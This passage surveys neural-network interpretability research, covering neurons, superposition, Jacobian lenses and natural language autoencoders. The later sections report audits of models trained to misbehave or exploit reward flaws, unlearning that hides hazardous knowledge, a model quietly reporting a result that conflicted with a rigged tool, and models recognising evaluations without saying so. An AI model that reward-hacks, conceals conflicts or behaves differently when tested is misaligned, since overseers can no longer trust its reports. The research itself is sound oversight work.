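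Most researchers blamed superposition for the difficulty of reading single neurons. If unrelated features share each neuron, naming neurons is of little use. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gave this view some support. The set of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 has gaps. The paper used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps, and to split some polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to describe.

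Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition, though. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without it. The features may lie at an angle to the unit axes, as in the two-unit tomato layer, they may be stored in a nonlinear form, as the hour was on the clock, or the representation may combine parts without having separate features.

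### What a modern neuron does

Most current language models use gated neurons, which are more complicated than the units of the tomato network. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out the version called SwiGLU, which the Llama and OLMo models use. Each neuron has three weight vectors, all as long as the residual stream. The first two produce two numbers from the stream's current vector x:

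- gate = w_gate · x
- input = w_in · x

The neuron's activation is then

a = Swish(gate) × input

where Swish(z) = z × σ(z) and σ is the same function as in a linear probe. Swish hardly changes large positive numbers and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the gate controls how much of the input gets through. Finally, the neuron adds a × w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is its third weight vector.

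| Gate | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.36 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.36 |

The gate is open in the first two rows and nearly closed in the last two. A positive activation adds w_out to the stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the same neuron can have opposite effects. Researchers call the two signs of a neuron's activation its poles and often describe them separately.

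After training, a neuron's output vector w_out is fixed, so the neuron can only add or subtract a multiple of it, whatever text it is responding to. Its contribution can therefore be quite different from what makes it fire. For example, a "depletion neuron" removes the direction of its own gate vector from the residual stream. If that direction stood for a concept, the passages that activate the neuron would show the concept, and an investigator who looked only at those passages would name the neuron after something it removes.

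### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reconsidered the case against interpreting single neurons by looking at what neurons contribute to the model's output. Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel (John) and on one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper), and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Going by its inputs alone, the neuron is as polysemantic as the one for cats and cars. An automated description from earlier work, based on when the neuron activates, does not mention John.

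This neuron's gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting w_out. Suppose the gate is 2 and the input is −1.5, as in the second row of the table. The neuron then adds −2.64 × w_out to the stream. If adding w_out once would lower the model's score for "John" by 0.5, adding −2.64 × w_out raises it by 2.64 × 0.5 = 1.32. If later layers do not interfere, the odds of "John" against a word whose score stays the same rise by a factor of e^1.32, or about 3.7.

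To see how typical this is, Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector into words. In about 1 per cent or less of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This counts against strong superposition in the neurons. If unrelated features shared most neurons, we would expect the neurons' output vectors to be mixtures too, with other neurons cancelling the unwanted part. But because the lens translates vectors into words, the count may miss contributions that no word expresses.

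The result also does not change the mix of inputs that the neuron responds to. Someone who used the John neuron to detect passages about the Gospels would get false alarms from passages about password cracking.

Shone and Dunlap addressed two other objections to reading single neurons. The first is that a vector's meaning might change from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers couldn't be compared. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so an investigator could still read how the model recalled it.

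### Recursive generalization

Cammarata, who helped find the classic examples and now works at Goodfire, goes further in the essay and disputes that superposition was ever the right explanation for them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata traced the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The other classic example was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and the two concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

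Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and a design that prevented deep layers from learning properly. To test this, Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons of smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This helps distinguish the two explanations, because under superposition a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron, as the toy networks did. The result is good evidence about image classifiers. But a language model has to store vastly more than InceptionV1,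 which only has to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so the pressure to share neurons could be much greater in a language model.

Cammarata calls the rival explanation recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and, during training, gains others related to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The strings "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated to someone who saw only the trained network.

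In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

As Cammarata says, the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activity came just before the word "boat", but the audit missed this because its tool analysed only the preceding text.

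These corrections all reduce the number of unrelated jobs, so they call for some caution. People can often find a link between two things once they know there is supposed to be one, and annotators in the BERT study saw patterns even in some sets of random sentences. It would help to pair jobs from different neurons at random, as a control, and see how often judges still call them related. Watching a neuron acquire its jobs during training gives better evidence than finding a link afterwards, because the explanation holds only if the neuron starts responding to "diy" after "iy" and before "do it yourself".

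The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis, and other researchers quickly disagreed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim.

Readable neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained transformer that is short of capacity to use something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the resources needed to correct the errors would probably outweigh the gains. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

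Llama 3.1 8B has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. Each of its 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752, and they all add their output vectors to the same 4,096-dimensional stream. Those vectors must overlap, even if each represents a single concept. Interpreting a direction in the stream may therefore require a sparse autoencoder or a probe, even when the neurons that write to it can be interpreted without one.

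### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November 2026, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). It describes three ways neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit of analysis. They might have no identifiable role of their own, they might respond strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. Cammarata is one of the study's five authors, so the study is not an independent check on the essay.

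The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss starts at 2.0, a rise of 2.9 per cent takes it to 2.058, which lowers the geometric mean of p by about 5.6 per cent. Removing more than nine tenths of the activations therefore makes the model's predictions only modestly worse, which suggests that an investigator can mostly ignore weak activations, which are the hardest to describe.

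Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does when it fires strongly. For each firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They grouped firings with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron with a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

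In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method but, unlike Tigges and colleagues, regard polysemantic neurons as widespread. Their system breaks a neuron's activity into separate meanings, groups these, and revises the description of each group by checking it against the neuron's real activations. The resulting descriptions predicted activity significantly better than ones written in a single attempt. The two studies disagree partly because Liu and colleagues count the meanings of the texts that activate a neuron, while Tigges and colleagues count the roles it plays in the network. The John neuron would have at least two meanings by the first count but could have only one role by the second.

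To test their descriptions, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. They then used the descriptions for three tasks:

- **Detection.** A language model that had only the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Putting the predictions in place of the real activity undid 73 per cent of the damage that removing the neuron causes, as a share of the most that could be undone.
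- **Writing new text.** Passages written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is weaker than it appears, because the comparison passages were random text rather than near misses, so descriptions that are too broad could still score well. The simulation score is a harder test, since it measures how far the description preserves the neuron's effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, and it looks somewhat high because it is a percentage of the damage that the best possible substitute could undo, not of the total damage. If removing a neuron caused 10 units of damage and the best substitute could undo 8, a score of 73 per cent would mean undoing 5.8 of the 10. The third task shows that the descriptions do more than summarize passages the agents had already seen.

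### Small circuits

A year earlier, Arora and colleagues, who had no connection to Goodfire, found another reason to take neurons seriously. They compared neurons with layer outputs, and also with the features of sparse autoencoders, to see which gave the smaller circuit for making a verb agree with its subject.

Their data came in pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Let m be the model's score for the right verb ("are") minus its score for the wrong one ("is"). To decide which neurons belong in the circuit, Arora and colleagues gave each neuron a score:

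score = (change in activation between the two openings) × (rate at which m changes with the activation)

If a neuron's activation is 0.5 for "The parent" and 2.0 for "The parents", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The neurons with the highest scores make up the circuit.

The researchers then fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the behaviour was left:

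faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means all the neurons are fixed at their averages. For example, if m is 4.4 for the full model, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.4 with nothing, faithfulness is (3.6 − 0.4)/(4.4 − 0.4) = 0.8. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, the model should then lose its preference for the right verb.

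Circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features when the scores were calculated with the best method. This removes one of the main arguments for using autoencoders to trace circuits, since neurons need no extra training and leave no unexplained error.

The method also worked on a task less simple than verb agreement, one with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for specific steps, such as going from a city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answer.

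### Larger models need more neurons per token

Circuits of a few hundred neurons explain one behaviour on one kind of sentence, but a full account of how a model predicts a token involves far more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stop its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent, a figure taken from Tigges and colleagues. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts.

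In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed more neurons in total.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
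| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one minute per neuron, reading the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token of the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 200 days without a break. In every family, the number needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. But it still grew, so a falling share is a poor sign that models are getting easier to understand.

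The study also found that the figure of 92.2 per cent depends on leaving out the model's shared expert, which is active on every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of this expert's activity. When it is included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough to stay within the budget. That is about one and a half times the original 7.8 per cent, but it is still a small share, so the main finding holds.

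Mixtures of experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

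None of this tests whether each neuron has a single function, because a network could need 286,000 neurons per token even if every one had a clear label. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

### Readable neurons and unexplained behaviour

Even if that study confirms the figure, a label for every neuron would not show how neurons work together, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made a similar objection. *Media Monitor* reports that he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the most advanced models. Hilton's number does not contradict Cammarata's, because Hilton's is about explaining what a model does and Cammarata's is about how many jobs a neuron has.

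The tomato network shows the difference on a small scale. An exact formula describes each of its three hidden units, but nobody could predict the network's answer from these formulas without also knowing how the output combines the units. A person can write out and check that combination by hand for three units, but in a network with hundreds of thousands of units in dozens of layers, they can check only a few paths and have to choose them in advance.

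The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related objection about the texts on which researchers test neurons. It argues that because this research aims to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, a neuron's description must also hold on unfamiliar text. The post suggests trying descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. High detection scores on ordinary passages do not meet this demanding standard.

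There is some evidence that examining neurons can help researchers investigate unexpected behaviour. In the companion piece *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models deliberately trained to misbehave with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also studied "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped to show how. In both cases, though, the investigators had an original model for comparison and knew roughly what kind of change to look for.

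Neurons worked well on simpler tasks, considering that using them requires no training. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

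Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-held main aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now prioritises work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that it does not put into words. The change applies to any kind of component, whether neurons or learned features.

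## Translating activity into words

An investigator who has found a direction, a curve or a neuron still has to name it. A language model already turns activity into words when it writes. After the last layer, it multiplies the residual-stream vector by a fixed matrix W_U, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector with a row is that token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An investigator can apply the same calculation to activity from the middle of the model.

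### The logit lens

The simplest method of this kind, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers. It takes the vector h from a middle layer and calculates

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm rescales the vector, as the model itself does before its last step. The tokens with the highest probabilities serve as a description of h.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer does. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "soft". If a middle layer stores redness in the second entry and later layers move it to the first, the lens will translate the middle layer's (0, 1) as "soft". Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so directions change little near the end of the model and the lens works well there. In earlier layers, the words it lists often make no sense.

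### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens corrects for these changes of direction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the study of line breaks, the paper comes from Anthropic, with Wes Gurnee as first author.

If one entry of h rises slightly, every entry of the final vector may change a little. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these rates of change. It differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

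J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is any position from t to the end of the text. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages, and each layer has its own J. Including later positions matters because a concept may affect words the model produces much later.

The averaging separates what a vector stands for from what the model is doing with it at the moment. Suppose a direction stands for "spider", and adding it changes the scores of three words by these amounts:

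| Text | "spider" | "8" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how many legs the animal has | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Asks what the animal spins | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Asks for the animal's name | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the animal in passing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first text alone, the direction looks as if it meant "8". On average, it does most to make the model say "spider".

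The readout for a vector h is then

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

In the two-dimensional example, J is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. It turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which W_U correctly translates as "red". The logit lens is the special case where J leaves every vector unchanged.

The same calculation gives each token a direction. If w is the token's row in W_U, the token's score before rescaling is w · (J h), which equals (wJ) · h. The vector wJ, called a J-lens vector, is therefore a concept direction in that layer. Unlike training a probe, computing this vector requires no labelled examples.

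An older method, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a question requires an unspoken step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. This makes sense, because training a map to predict the answer "8" does little to make it preserve the unspoken step "spider".

In the paper's introductory example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the request "Count to five and introspect deeply" and wrote only the numbers. In the middle layers, the lens also returned "halfway" and "done", which follow the progress of the count but appear in neither the request nor the answer, and words such as "thoughts" and "AI", which fit the second half of the request. In the last few layers, its output switched to the token the model was about to write.

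Readouts are typically mostly noise in the first third of the model, words for concepts related to the task from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, and predictions of the next token after that. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. Some readouts from the middle layers also make no sense.

### The J-space

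A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together may span the whole stream. Without limits on how they are combined, every activation vector could then be written as a mixture of words, usually in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25.

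The triangle of features from the discussion of superposition illustrates this. If its three directions are J-lens vectors and k is 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin, not the whole plane. The point in the J-space nearest to the vector (0, 1) is (−0.43, 0.75), on the second ray. This point is the vector's J-space component, and it has 75 per cent of the vector's squared length. The remainder, (0.43, 0.25), has the other 25 per cent.

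About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in Claude's middle layers. Together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activity, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. Suppose h contains an amount a of the J-lens vector for "spider" and an amount b of the one for "ant". The edited vector is

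h + (b − a) × spider + (a − b) × ant

If a is 3 and b is 0.5, this removes 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 units of "ant". Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same.

For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the sentence nor the answer. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, swapping in a random alternative produced the answer matching that alternative in 70 per cent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

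The "ant" vector might have worked because it contained some of "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two edits took effect. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17 per cent earlier, so the model used the animal before it computed the number. The lens also showed longer chains of steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

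A harder test is whether one edit works for many purposes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the edit was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, and swaps of number words had the lowest success rate.

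These experiments do not show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity. To test this, the researchers measured a concept without the lens, by averaging activity over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split the result into its J-space component, which typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When they also held the J-space fixed, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into it, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6 per cent.

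The contrast was sharper when the model had to report something. When told to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer", but after a swap it said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swapping the J-space components of independently measured concepts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders. Because the J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on output, the method builds in some link between the J-space and speech, which makes the results for unspoken steps more informative.

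### What the model does without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about the passage. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. *J-Space*, an explainer from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes these as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

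"Spanish" appeared in the readouts during all four tasks, including the two that the swap did not affect.

The line-break task, which requires the model to track a line's length, shows an even clearer separation between using a quantity and reporting it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a wrapped passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use a quantity in one form and produce a second, reportable form when asked.

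To see what depends on the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that the removal would affect its internal steps. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. The model stayed fluent, but its predictions on ordinary text sometimes became generic, as when it lost track of the topic of a clinical paper.

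Without the J-space, the model's scores on multiple-choice questions held up, but its scores on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's public summary is therefore too broad when it lists recalling simple facts among the things the model does without the J-space. Scores for translation, summarising and writing sonnets also fell well below the intact model's. Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text it wrote then contained the intermediate results.

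### Does the rest have a verbal form?

Over 90 per cent of the activity lies outside the J-space, but the line-break experiment shows that such activity can represent things we have words for. Both people and the model have an expression for a line of 46 characters, yet the activity that sets the line break is not in that form. Some evidence does suggest that much of the activity outside the J-space has no verbal form, since most sparse-autoencoder features lie there and mainly track syntax and other low-level bookkeeping.

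Variance is also a poor measure of how many concepts the activity contains. Among vectors that each represent a single nameable concept, a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance lay in the J-space. The rest may contain details about the concept that nobody has identified, or the same concept in forms that other parts of the model use.

The lens also misses things that do have names. Its vocabulary is a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", if at all. A concept that takes a sentence to explain may be spread thinly over many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found direct evidence that their list is incomplete. In the middle of the model, the next layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which suggests many parts of the model read them. In some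 of these layers, though, it amplifies certain sparse-autoencoder features even more. They suspect those features lie closer to the directions the model actually uses to make information available to many of its parts.

The single-token limit may also explain why swapping number words failed. The model may represent small numbers in the right way but along directions that do not match the tokens "two" and "three". Alternatively, it may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

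The paper's title refers to a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists known for their work on this theory, call the J-space "a reportable subframe" in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. A frame here is a list of directions that may have more entries than the space has dimensions. The term fits the evidence well because the reportable directions are a small part of a longer list that the model also uses. The commentary came out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, and the paper changed partly in response, so the commentary is informed criticism but not an independent replication.

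Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-break result with blindsight, a condition in which people with a damaged visual field can guess better than chance where something is, although they report seeing nothing. In both cases, information guides behaviour without being available for report. The comparison is limited because the model can usually report the line length when asked.

Even a complete vocabulary of concepts would leave out how they relate to each other. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not specify that the spider has eight legs.

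### Later lenses

Researchers soon proposed improvements. The R-lens calculates the rates of change with layerwise relevance propagation, to get better readings from early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built on the R-lens with the J++ lens. They noticed that some positions in a text contribute very noisy rates of change, which spoil the average. Their method sorts the activation vectors in each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts.

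The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J in the formula above. In tests, it revealed the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, although this finding is preliminary. The average is cleaner, but the lens is still limited to the same vocabulary.

By late November 2026, there were enough lens variants for the pseudonymous writer mischief (2026) to draw a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*. The survey loosely defines a lens as something that turns activations into output that is somewhat interpretable and "maybe causally relevant". It also points to WorkspaceBench, a set of tests for comparing lenses, which is useful because readers can easily mistake a plausible list of words for a correct one.

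### Natural language autoencoders

A more ambitious approach replaces the ranked list with ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two models to do this together. The verbalizer describes an activation vector in up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. A sparse autoencoder has the same overall design but uses a list of feature strengths instead of text.

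The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation vector inserted where one token's vector would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. A final linear step turns its activity at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

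If z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt vector, the error is

|h − R(z)|²

Ordinary training teaches the reconstructor to reduce this error, with descriptions as inputs and the original vectors as correct answers. The verbalizer needs a different method because one can't reduce the error by changing a word by a tiny amount. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If one description of a vector leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.5, training makes the first more likely.

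The reconstruction error can fall even when z is unreadable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be attending to at the end of a passage. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting style. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

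They measured success by the share of variance explained, which is the same as R²:

1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean vector)

If the average squared distance is 0.8 and the average error is 0.24, the share is 0.7. Training on summaries alone gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

These figures look much better than the 10 per cent for the J-space, but they do not mean that words can express most of the activity. Someone who has a copy of the tomato network and reads "redness 0.9, softness 0.6" can calculate its hidden activity, (1.2, 0.3, 1.5), exactly, even though the description has no word for what unit 2 computes. The reconstructor is likewise built from a copy of the target, so a description of the input passage may let it recreate the activity that such a passage produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues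 report that descriptions sometimes quote the original passage word for word. Quotation can't be the whole explanation, because many passages are longer than their descriptions, but a good reconstruction does not by itself establish that the description explains the vector.

### How informative the descriptions are

The researchers tested descriptions on five tasks where they knew something that the activity should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores generally rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that descriptions improve with training but not that they reveal anything hidden.

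The investigations of real behaviour are better evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, and in one case before the message contained any obvious clue. This led them to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

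In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse-autoencoder features, supported this.

Editing a description can also change what the model writes. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activity. When they added the difference strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house",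 but the method worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

That edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adding the resulting difference, made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer, so this is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the model's behaviour in this setting changed with small details of the prompt.

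Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI agent investigating a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. The model's training data had included documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. Agents with the autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The comparison is not quite even, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model and so had also learned about the Oxford study, whereas the sparse autoencoder had to learn its features from general text. Some of the answer may therefore have come from what the verbalizer had already learned rather than from the activation vector, though it would still be useful to an auditor.

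### False details and hidden codes

Descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than those about names or quotations, and that most false statements were at least related to the passage. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant throughout training.

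A statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement also damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single statement is true. Both checks rely on statements about the input, which a person can compare with the original text, whereas a statement such as "the model suspects a test" cannot be checked that way.

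To get around this, the researchers varied how much a situation looked like a test and measured whether the descriptions changed with it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it recognised a test. Descriptions also indicated recognition in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, but both of the flagged sessions were about designing tests. Rewriting the evaluations to look more realistic generally lowered the figures or left them unchanged. The measure therefore tends to change in the expected direction, but its absolute values mean little. On one evaluation, it detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript.

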